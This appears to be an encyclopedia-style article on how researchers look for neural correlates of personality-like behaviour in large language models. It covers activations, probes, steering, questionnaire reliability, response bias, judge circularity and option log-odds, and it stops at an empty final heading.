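# Neural correlates of personality-like behaviour in large language models

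## Background: what it means for a model's behaviour to have a neural correlate

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. A neural correlate of its personality-like behaviour is a measurable quantity, either inside the model or in the probabilities it gives to words, that varies with how strongly the behaviour shows a trait such as warmth or caution. The term comes from neuroscience, where researchers look for differences in brain structure and activity that accompany differences in people's traits. Researchers who study language models have a great advantage over neuroscientists because they can inspect every internal state of the network, change it precisely, and start again from the same state, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*.

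That advantage depends on having the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The developers of the strongest commercial models keep these private, so most of the evidence comes from downloadable ("open-weight") models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters.

### From text to activations

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

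In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example prompt, "New Orleans is in", the vector for the last word receives information from the vectors for all the words before it. A feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. It expands the vector into a longer one, applies a non-linear function to the entries, and projects the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the block's units, or neurons, and some researchers look for correlates of traits in individual neurons.

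Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what was there already, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at one token position in this form:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. It is an activation, a list of numbers that a model computes at a given layer for a given token. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the parts of a transformer (the standard design of language models) pass information across layers and positions only through the residual stream. If an early layer computes something about the tone of a conversation, a later layer can read it only from the residual stream, which is why so many searches for trait correlates start there.

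After the last layer, the model normalises the vector of the final token and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum:

p(next token) = softmax(W · norm(h_L))

where W is the unembedding matrix and h_L the activation after the last layer. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Only one activation enters the formula. Everything earlier in the conversation that bears on the next word, including an instruction to be friendly, has to affect the output through that single vector.

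### Traits, personas and the default character

A trait is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, though the acts that express it can look quite different. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) takes this idea from the psychologist Gordon Allport and gives the example of agreeableness, which may appear as reassurance in one situation and as a willingness to compromise in another. One friendly sentence is weak evidence of a trait because it may reflect only what psychologists call a state, such as being cheerful for an afternoon.

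The standard description of human personality, the Big Five, consists of five broad traits: openness (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (diligence, order), extraversion (energy, sociability), agreeableness (kindness, cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and irritation). The research behind it started with dictionary words because, according to the lexical hypothesis, people have coined words for most of the personality differences that matter in their dealings with one another. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) recounts the history. In 1936 Allport and Henry Odbert found almost 18,000 such words in an unabridged English dictionary. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell started from 4,500 of them and cut them to 35 variables, mostly because factor analysis of a larger set cost too much at the time.

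Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that account for the correlations among many ratings. If people rated high on "orderly" also tend to be rated high on "responsible" and "dependable", the three words load on one factor. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalysed data from eight samples and found "five relatively strong and recurrent factors and nothing more of any consequence". Lewis Goldberg named them the Big Five in 1981 because each is very broad. In 1990 he recovered them from people's self-ratings on 1,710 adjectives.

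*Construct and criterion validity of the HEXACO Medium School Inventory Extended (MSI-E)* lists studies of personality words in Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish that found six factors rather than five. *Observer Bias* criticises the lexical approach for analysing relations among words for behaviour rather than behaviour itself. This objection is stronger for language models than for people, because a model can learn from text which trait words go together without having the corresponding tendencies. Researchers still widely use the Big Five for models. They derive a behavioural index, a number that summarises trait-like behaviour, from questionnaires or from ratings of generated text.

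Models also differ from people in how many characters they can speak as. A persona is a character, such as a pirate or a strict tutor, that a prompt or further training makes a model speak as. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that the term has no precise definition yet and that recent work uses it interchangeably with traits, roles and characters.

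When nobody requests a persona, a chat model speaks as its default character, also called the Assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns during pre-training to simulate the people and fictional characters in a large body of text in order to predict that text. During post-training, developers refine one particular character by reinforcing the answers they prefer. On this account, the Assistant resembles a character in a story that the network generates, and the character's traits need not be traits of the network. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is.

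Experiments need a practical definition of the default character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open models the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles. They also ran the questions with no system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself", and took the activations from those runs as the default.

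### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a label or score from a model's activations. Probes leave the model as it is. Steering changes what the model computes, by adding a chosen vector v to the activations while it generates text:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets how strongly v is added to h. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes the common way to compute v, which is to subtract the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. If h is (2, −1, 0.5), v is (0.5, 0, 1) and α is 2, the next layer receives (3, −1, 2.5) and processes it as if the earlier layers had produced it. A negative α shifts h in the opposite direction. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), the sign determines whether the addition injects a concept or suppresses it. The model's parameters don't change, so the intervention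 ends when the researcher stops adding the vector.

Some writers also use "steering" to mean prompting. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) restricts the term to changes in the activations, the only sense relevant to neural correlates, and cites several studies in which the effect was fragile and depended heavily on the steering strength, α. The same α can have a much larger effect in one network than in another, because the typical length of an activation differs between networks. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore express the strength as a fraction of that length.

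### Why the existence of a correlate is trivial

Suppose that a model gives the word "glad" a probability of 0.30 after one prompt and 0.02 after another. The parameters are the same in both runs, and the output probabilities depend on the prompt only through the last activation, so the last activations must differ. The same argument applies to every difference in output probabilities between a friendly reply and a curt one. It doesn't apply to differences caused by random sampling, which can produce two different replies from the same probabilities. Without further detail, the claim that a model's warmth has a neural correlate therefore means only that the model computes its output.

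*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformers, different prompts almost surely produce different last-token activations. The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. The paper rules out the first case by constructing parameters for which the distance is not zero. It then shows that training by gradient descent cannot move a randomly initialised model into that set. Exceptions have to be engineered deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical starting vectors. In billions of comparisons on six language models, no two different prompts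 produced the same activation.

The last activation therefore identifies the whole prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) concludes that recovering the text has a single correct answer, and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently. This complicates research on traits. If a researcher instructs a model to be warm in one condition and cold in the other, a powerful enough decoder can recover the instruction from the activations and tell the conditions apart, even if the model ignores the instruction. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) had already reached a similar result for grammar. It found that activations hold as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself, so the remaining question is how easily that information can be extracted.

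Causal experiments do not solve this problem on their own. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a method that translates a network's internal states into the steps of a proposed algorithm, swaps part of the translated state between two inputs, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be. In one experiment, randomly initialised language models matched the proposed algorithm perfectly even though they could not do the task.

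Researchers can find out whether a correlate is compact, meaning that one direction in activation space, or a few directions or units among many thousands, accounts for the variation in a trait. In the simplest case, projecting an activation onto a single direction gives one number, which should rise and fall with the trait. This matters because information that can be decoded linearly may also be easy for later parts of the model to read out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends linear decoding as a decent heuristic for this, in neuroscience as in deep learning. The heuristic can fail, though. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them in plainly non-linear form, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts in neural networks are non-linear too. A failed search for a direction therefore does not prove that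 the information is missing.

### Five tests for a correlate

Even a compact correlate can track something other than the intended trait. Herrmann and Levinstein faced this problem with beliefs, and proposed that an internal state counts as belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across topics and used by the model. Similarly, a correlate of a trait should pass tests of decoding, generalisation, specificity, control and default behaviour, and it can also pass these by degree.

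A hypothetical example shows how the tests work. A researcher tells a model to answer 200 questions warmly, then to answer the same questions coldly, and subtracts the average activation of the cold answers from that of the warm ones. The researcher calls the difference the model's direction for warmth. But the warm answers are full of exclamation marks, while the cold ones have none, and the direction actually tracks the punctuation.

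Decoding requires that the correlate predict the trait score on examples that were not used to find it. The imagined direction separates new answers to the same two instructions almost perfectly, because they also differ in their exclamation marks. High accuracy can be easy to achieve in real studies too. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, trained linear probes to tell which of the Big Five each of the 60 statements in a standard questionnaire belongs to. In all the models they tried, which had 2 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy was already high a fifth of the way through the layers. This is good evidence that the models can sort statements about personality, but it doesn't show that they have a personality. Comparing against a baseline makes the test stricter. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measured what activations add to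 a prediction beyond a simpler source such as word identity. The imagined direction would add nothing beyond a plain count of exclamation marks.

A probe for warmth that actually tracks exclamation marks fails on generalisation, which requires the correlate to hold up under new wording and in new situations. It would miss the warmth in a letter of condolence with no exclamation marks, and could find warmth in an angry complaint with five. Probes for truth have failed in a similar way. Researchers had trained them on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", with no negations in the set. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a collection of common facts dropped from over 80% to 40–60%, roughly the level of guessing. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that such a probe's earlier success still shows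 that the activations carry information correlated with the target, even if the probe has picked up a related property instead.

Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of check in their search for sparse features (directions of which only a few are active at once). For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of high-trait and low-trait reactions to shared situations, then rewrote them with different vocabulary and syntax. Their conscientiousness feature was active in 316 more high-trait than low-trait reactions before the rewriting and 329 more after it. For neuroticism, the gap shrank from 274 to 151, so that feature was probably responding partly to wording.

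A correlate is specific if it follows the trait in question and not a neighbouring trait or some general quality of the text. Exclamation marks accompany excitement, alarm and advertising, so the imagined direction would rise for all three. Real traits are also hard to separate. When Harada and Hamada set selected feed-forward units to extreme values to push a model's answer towards agreeableness or neuroticism, the answer often changed to extraversion.

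Control requires that changing the correlate changes the behaviour. The imagined direction could mislead even a careful researcher into thinking it meets this requirement. Steering with it makes the model write more exclamation marks, and an LLM judge (a language model that rates how strongly a text expresses a trait) may well rate the result as warmer. Steering the other way removes the exclamation marks but leaves the advice just as kind. The researcher has shown a causal effect on the rating, but not on warmth. Scoring the text without its punctuation, or counting something like offers of help, would reveal the error.

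Controlling a trait has also proved harder than decoding it. Harada and Hamada could shift a probe's prediction to the trait they chose in up to about 80% of cases, but could shift the model's own label in only up to about 50%. Even that required changing a large set of units, the 30% most selective for the trait, and changing units in a single layer had almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter model with one feature per trait, and tested it on situations they had not used to find the features. The share of high-trait choices moved in the expected direction for all five traits, but for openness it rose only from 0.521 to 0.544 when steered up and fell only to 0.516 when steered down.

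A correlate could do well on all of this and still describe only how a model plays a part on request. The default-behaviour test requires it to predict, from activations alone, how the model behaves when nobody has asked for a persona, such as which of its ordinary replies will be warmer or in which conversations it will turn cold. The imagined direction would predict punctuation, so its forecasts of warmth would be worthless if the default character is considerate but uses few exclamation marks. Lu and colleagues came closer to passing this test, though for resemblance to the Assistant rather than a Big Five trait. In their three models, of 27 to 70 billion parameters, movement along the direction that separates the Assistant from other roles predicted when a model would slip into behaviour unlike its usual character.

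## Measuring personality-like behaviour from the outside

Finding a neural correlate requires measuring both the network and its behaviour. Errors in measuring behaviour limit what the search can find, however complete the record of the activations. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) distinguishes three sources of data in personality psychology: people's reports about themselves, ratings by observers, and records of what people do in structured situations. Research on language models has counterparts to all three, and multiple-choice scenarios are also common. Some researchers also compute trait scores from a model's activations, but those scores can't serve as an independent check on an internal correlate.

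### Questionnaires, scenarios, judged text and tasks

A self-report questionnaire is a list of short statements, or items, and the model rates how well each one describes it. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) uses items such as "I value cooperation over competition", rated from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). A high rating on this one raises the agreeableness score. Other items are reverse-keyed, which means that agreement lowers the score. Agreeing with "I keep my cool", for example, lowers the neuroticism score. Researchers flip the ratings on reverse-keyed items, then average the ratings on all of a trait's items to get its score. Some researchers let the model write its rating, while others compare the probabilities it assigns to the answer options.

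Questionnaires are easy to administer and have human norms, but they suit language models poorly. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) gave three standard questionnaires to eight models, most with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The models refused about half the items when they could answer in their own words.

Lee and colleagues built the TRAIT benchmark to replace such statements with decisions. They started from 71 items, 44 from the Big Five Inventory (BFI) and 27 from a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions. For each description, the researchers drew 20 everyday situations at random from a large database. GPT-4 then picked the five most relevant and wrote a scenario around each, which made 8,000 questions.

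The item "I'm outgoing and sociable", for example, led to a scenario about a user who walks to clear their mind. Inviting friends has made the walks social instead of peaceful, and the user asks what to do. Two of the four options express high extraversion (keep the social walks, or invite a new friend to a mindfulness class) and two express low extraversion (walk alone, or take up a quiet hobby). A model scores higher the more often it picks the high-extraversion options. Two psychology professionals checked a sample of 200 items and identified the intended level 97.5% of the time.

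Models refused only about 3% of the TRAIT questions. Reversing the order of the options changed 34% of their answers on the Big Five part, compared with 62% on the BFI. Paraphrasing changed roughly a quarter of the answers on both, so the format solved only some of the problems. Answers also varied a lot with the situation. For extraversion, in 53% of cases models split three to two across the five scenarios built from the same description. It is also somewhat unclear what the choices mean, since a model that recommends social walks may be guessing what the user wants.

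Open text is closer to the way people use a model. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 20 everyday user prompts that invite a behaviour, such as caution, without requiring it. For example, a prompt might ask which cleaning products are safe to mix. An LLM judge then rates on a numerical scale how well a statement such as "this reply is cautious" describes the reply. Cost is the main reason to use a judge. Three judges rated 2,500 replies, each skipping replies from its own developer's models, and 151 people rated 300 of the replies.

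Behavioural tasks record a model's choices. In the Columbia Card Task, which Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) adapted for *The Personality Illusion*, the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points and bad cards lose them, so turning over more cards indicates more risk-taking. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked a model about a moral dilemma, asked again after stating a user's opposite opinion, and recorded whether the model changed its answer to agree.

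### The case for questionnaire scores

A score is reliable if it is consistent, and valid if it measures the intended trait. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, approaches 1 when scores on the items for a trait rise and fall together.

The best evidence that models' questionnaire scores can be both comes from *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (Serapio-García and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025; first circulated in 2023). The researchers tested 18 models, each with 1,250 prompt variations that combined 50 short biographies (one character blogs about saltwater aquariums and is allergic to peanuts), five wordings of the instruction and five versions of the answer scale. They gave the model each item separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

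Reliability depended mainly on instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM with 62 billion parameters averaged in the mid to high 0.90s on alpha and two similar measures. For the untuned model of the same size, alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 across the traits. The researchers then compared scores for the same trait on two questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the BFI. The average correlation was 0.90 for GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM, 0.59 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, and about zero for the untuned Llama 2 models.

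Two questionnaires can share the same flaws, so the team also checked the questionnaire scores against text the models generated. They prompted four models to play characters with nine levels of each trait and to write social media posts in character. An existing tool then estimated personality from the posts. These estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

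A prompt that asks for an extremely extraverted character affects both the questionnaire answers and the posts, so the higher correlation shows that these models carry out such an instruction consistently in two kinds of writing. It isn't evidence that questionnaires work better on models than on people, and it leaves open whether a questionnaire can reveal anything about the default character.

### How far the scores move

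In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested how models' answers vary with details that should not matter. Their test suite, PERSIST, covers 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters and more than 2 million responses. In most experiments the models always chose the most probable token, which removes random sampling as a cause of variation. They asked the questions one at a time in a single conversation, and repeated the questionnaire in 250 random orders.

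Larger models gave steadier answers, but even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the standard deviation of the answers to a single question was above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A BFI trait score averages about nine questions, so its standard deviation would be only about 0.1 if the answers varied independently. But they may well vary together, because each answer becomes part of the context for the next.

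Tosato and colleagues also wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing added to the variation that reordering had caused, while in the 19 smaller models it made no significant difference. Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the large models more consistent and the small ones much less consistent. Many of the models whose activations researchers study are in the smaller group, and for these it is safer to ask each question in a fresh conversation.

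The human-centred wording of the items does not explain the instability. When the researchers replaced "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", and adapted other items similarly, the answers varied about as much as before. Letting models reason before answering generally increased the variation.

Stable answers can mislead as well. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the trait from response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item. They write each answer x as

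x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ the trait, b the response bias and ε random noise. The sign k is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. Take a model that answers 4 to everything on a five-point scale. Its average is 4 on both kinds of item, which the equation explains with a trait at the midpoint of 3 and a bias of +1. A questionnaire with no reversed items would instead give this model a high trait score with perfect consistency. Five of the 56 models in the study did give the same answer to every item.

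Among 20,993 people, those who agreed more with ordinary items agreed less with reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the Big Five, but among the 56 models the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. Meyer and colleagues calculate from this that response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Commercial models showed less response bias than open ones, but more than the average person.

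The bias also distorts alpha. Across 29 questionnaire scales and tasks, alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96 where few or no items were reversed, and fell to around zero or below where reversed and non-reversed items were balanced. Behavioural tasks showed the same pattern. If the risky option in a gamble is always labelled B, a model that tends to choose B because of its label will look like a risk-taker.

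These results are compatible with the high reliability that Serapio-García and colleagues found. The IPIP-NEO has a nearly even mix of ordinary and reversed items, so response bias would have lowered their alphas rather than raised them. Serapio-García and colleagues also compared characters played by a single model, whereas Meyer and colleagues compared the default answers of many models. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) compared 244 models and found that differences between them made up only 3% of the variance in Big Five scores. A questionnaire can therefore distinguish the personas that a model adopts on request and still be nearly useless for distinguishing one model from another.

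### Whether self-reports predict behaviour

Han and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with behaviour in 12 instruction-tuned models, from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model completed the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then did tasks on risk-taking, stereotyping, sycophancy and honesty. The honesty tasks tested whether the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy, and whether that confidence stayed the same when the model reconsidered its answer. The researchers ran everything 27 times per model, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three sampling temperatures.

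Research on people predicts the direction of the association for most pairs of trait and task. For instance, people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. In the models, only about 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only Qwen3, with 235 billion parameters, did clearly better than chance, matching the expected direction in 82% of cases.

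Personas widened the gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour. Han and colleagues told the models to be agreeable, then tested whether they could statistically distinguish these runs from ordinary ones. Self-reported agreeableness separated them easily, with regression coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4, but sycophancy, which should rise with agreeableness, had coefficients between −0.05 and 0.32. A persona with strong self-regulation likewise had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

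Some of this may be due to the tests. Even in people, traits correlate with behaviour in economic tasks at only about 0.1 to 0.2, as Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026) point out in *Stories of Your Life as Others*. They also suspect that the personas were not detailed enough. In their own experiment, a model received a description of about 1,000 words based on a real person's questionnaire results and answered a life-story interview in character. A second model read only the interview and filled in a personality questionnaire for the character. Across 290 people, the recovered trait scores correlated with the originals at 0.75. A detailed persona can clearly shape long stretches of text, but telling a story in character is different from making risky choices in character.

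*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as *The Personality Illusion*, tested another explanation, that the Big Five are too broad to predict behaviour in a single task. It asked 11 models how they intended to behave in a specific task, such as whether they would flip cards carefully in a card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the models' answers correlated with their behaviour at 0.40 on average for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07.

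Most of that advantage disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. The correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy, and just two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. Self-reports on sycophancy were fairly similar in the two set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), but sycophantic behaviour in one was unrelated to sycophantic behaviour in the other (−0.02). Apparently the questionnaire had changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. A study of neural correlates can have the same problem if it takes activations from a conversation that already contains the trait questions.

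To rule out the possibility that human trait words don't fit language models, Contreras wrote 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five consistent factors, with alphas of at least 0.93. However, the scores correlated with human ratings of the models' replies at only 0.09 on average, while human raters and LLM judges agreed with each other at 0.51. Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly below the average model on guardedness in its self-reports, but well above it in human ratings. Scenario questions and self-reports about the same behaviours also ranked the models in unrelated orders.

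The evidence against using self-reports as a stand-in for behaviour is therefore strong, at least for a model's default character. Researchers still publish self-report profiles without checking them against behaviour. For example, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) describes the profiles it found as coherent and relatively stable, but leaves behavioural validation outside its scope.

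### What noise does to a correlation

A weak correlation can also result from noisy measurements. Suppose that each measured score is a true score plus random error. The errors increase the spread of both scores but add nothing to the tendency of the scores to vary together, so the correlation between them shrinks. If reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not error, the size of the effect, known as attenuation, is

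r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose a direction in activation space has a true correlation of 0.7 with warmth. If the behavioural index of warmth has a reliability of 0.6 and the measurement along the direction has a reliability of 0.8, the researcher will observe a correlation of about 0.48, which is 0.7 multiplied by the square root of 0.6 × 0.8 (about 0.69). Even a perfect correlation would be observed as only 0.69. Two studies of the same direction could therefore report quite different correlations just because one used a longer questionnaire or more replies per model.

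Researchers can also apply the formula in reverse, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability to estimate the true one. Contreras did this for the 25 models. The reliability of the human ratings lay between 0.31 and 0.62, so the highest correlation any questionnaire could have had with them was between 0.55 and 0.78. For verbosity, the correction raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.71, although with so few models the estimate is very uncertain. For guardedness, it only changed the correlation from −0.14 to −0.18. People agreed fairly well about which models were guarded, so noise in the ratings can't explain why the self-reports failed to predict guardedness.

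The correction assumes that errors are random and independent. Response bias violates this assumption because it repeats from item to item, so it is counted as reliability even though it doesn't reflect the trait. If the two measurements share an error, the observed correlation can be too high instead of too low. In the warmth example, an observed correlation of 0.85 would exceed the ceiling of 0.69, which would be a reason to look for a shared error.

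### The danger of using one judge twice

LLM judges can introduce a shared error of this kind. In a common procedure, a researcher collects warm and cold replies, and a judge discards those that don't show the intended trait. The researcher computes a trait direction from the activations for the remaining replies and uses it to steer a model. The same judge then scores the steered text.

If the judge scores longer replies as warmer, the warm replies it keeps will tend to be long and the cold ones short, so the resulting direction will partly track length. Steering along that direction makes the model write more, and the judge gives the longer text a higher score for warmth. Testing on new replies doesn't reveal the error if the same judge labels those too. This can happen even if the judge is accurate on average, because selection concentrates its errors.

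Model judges sometimes rely on length more than people do. In Contreras's data, their ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Wigler and colleagues found that a model can have an advantage when it works on two stages of an experiment. One model removed biographical details from personality descriptions, then it and two others tried to match each life story to the right description out of five. The editing model was right 95% of the time and the other two about 79%. The researchers based their main result on the two that had not done the editing.

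Using a different judge for the final scores removes errors peculiar to one model, but not errors that judges share. Contreras found that models' self-reports of responsiveness, a broad factor for adapting to and engaging with the user, correlated at 0.53 with the combined ratings of judges from three companies, but at only 0.18 with human ratings. The correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings remained after controlling for length and formatting. With only 25 models, this evidence is suggestive, but measuring agreement among judges could not have revealed the problem.

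Human ratings of at least a sample of the text are hard to replace. Simple counts, such as the number of words or offers of help, are useful because they don't depend on a judge's opinion, but they need checking against human ratings too. Contreras counted phrases that typically signal a refusal and expected more of them from models that people considered guarded. The correlation between the count and the guardedness ratings was −0.42, and Contreras left the count out of the interpretation.

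## Token probabilities and word choice as correlates

Researchers can measure some possible correlates of a trait without an LLM judge or access to the model's activations. These include the probabilities the model gives to particular words, such as the answer options of a questionnaire, and features of the text it writes, such as sentence length or the share of emotional words. But both are so closely tied to the behaviour that a correlation with it can be true by definition, or can come from words the researcher put into the prompt.

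### Reading an answer from its probabilities

A researcher who records only a model's written answer discards most of the information in its output. Suppose that a model rates the statement "I am talkative" from 1 to 5 after each of two prompts, and gives the options these probabilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most probable | Expected score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.9 | 0.85 bits |
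| Second prompt | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 4 | 3.4 | 2.20 bits |

A program that always picks the most probable option records a 4 both times. The expected score, which is the average of the options weighted by their probabilities, drops from 3.9 to 3.4. For the second prompt, the sum is 1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.35 + 5 × 0.20. (The 0 in the table stands for a probability too small to show, because softmax never produces an exact zero.)

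The last column gives the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 bits when one option has all the probability, and log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, when all five are equally likely. After the second prompt the model is close to that maximum, so a written 4 is weak evidence of talkativeness. But entropy does not depend on the order of the options, so it is 1 bit whether a model splits its probability equally between 3 and 4 or between 1 and 5. The standard deviation does differ, at 0.5 for the first split and 2 for the second. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) also takes order into account, by plotting the surprisal of each option (the negative logarithm of its probability) along the scale.

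The 0.85 is how likely the model is to write that answer, which may not be its confidence that the statement fits. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, found that the probability a model gives an answer can be very different from the probability of the event the answer describes. They asked GPT-4.1 ten times to flip a coin, and it answered "heads" every time, with a probability of practically 1. When they asked it to roll a die, it gave "4" a probability of 0.96, which fell only to 0.92 when they specified a fair die.

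Researchers usually take the probabilities at the first token of the reply, but a chat model may begin with "My answer is" or a remark about being an AI. If the five answer digits together have a probability of only 0.02, rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 produces a neat distribution over replies that the model would almost never give.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting multiple-choice answers from ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The study simulated 32 million responses to political surveys, reversing the order of the options and adding or removing letter labels. It measured agreement across these versions with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. For the models with at least 32 billion parameters, kappa was only 0.27 when answers were taken from first-token probabilities.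 Starting the reply with "My answer is" raised it to 0.32, and allowing only tokens from the options raised it to 0.53. Having the model write its choice in a fixed format that permitted only valid options gave 0.74. The study simulated voters rather than testing personality, but label preferences distort trait scores too. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier evidence that correcting for order and labels moves models' survey answers towards a uniform distribution, so some apparent opinions may be mostly label preferences.

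### Why option log-odds have a linear correlate by construction

The log-odds of two options are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. They are a convenient trait score because they change gradually, unlike a written answer. They can also be calculated exactly from the model's last activation.

Let x be the final activation after normalisation, wᵢ the row of the unembedding matrix for option i, and bᵢ a constant that some models add to the score of each token. The score of option i is then wᵢ · x + bᵢ, where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Softmax divides by the same sum for every option, so that sum cancels in the ratio:

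log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · x + (bᵢ − bⱼ)

In the example, the log-odds of 4 over 3 are ln(0.85/0.05), or about 2.83, after the first prompt and ln(0.35/0.20), or about 0.56, after the second. The dot products of the two activations with w₄ − w₃ must therefore differ by about 2.27. This holds for any model with a standard output layer, including one with random parameters.

A trait score computed from option log-odds has a linear correlate at the last layer by construction. If a researcher trains a linear probe on the final normalised activations to predict the log-odds, the probe's success adds no evidence about personality, because the researcher could have computed the direction from the parameters without running the model.

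The direction is not specific to a trait. On a five-point scale, the log-odds of 5 over 1 use the same direction, w₅ − w₁, for "I am talkative" and "I worry a lot", so it is a direction for agreeing with statements. In multiple-choice tests such as the TRAIT benchmark of Lee and colleagues, the corresponding direction favours one letter over another. Asking each question with the options in both orders can remove a constant preference for a letter. If the log-odds of the high-trait option are 2.0 when it is labelled A and −1.0 when it is labelled B, their average of 0.5 is the preference for the content, and the preference for A adds 1.5 in the first case and subtracts 1.5 in the second.

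Expected scores and entropy also depend only on the last activation, but not linearly. With two options, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve as the log-odds rise, so a linear probe may predict it only approximately.

The argument doesn't extend to earlier layers, to activations from before the question, or to behaviour in another conversation. In those cases a direction could have failed to predict the score, so its success is informative. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) similarly separates the entropy of the distribution that an activation produces from the entropy one token later, which the activation does not determine on its own.

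### The Big Five in the probabilities of adjectives

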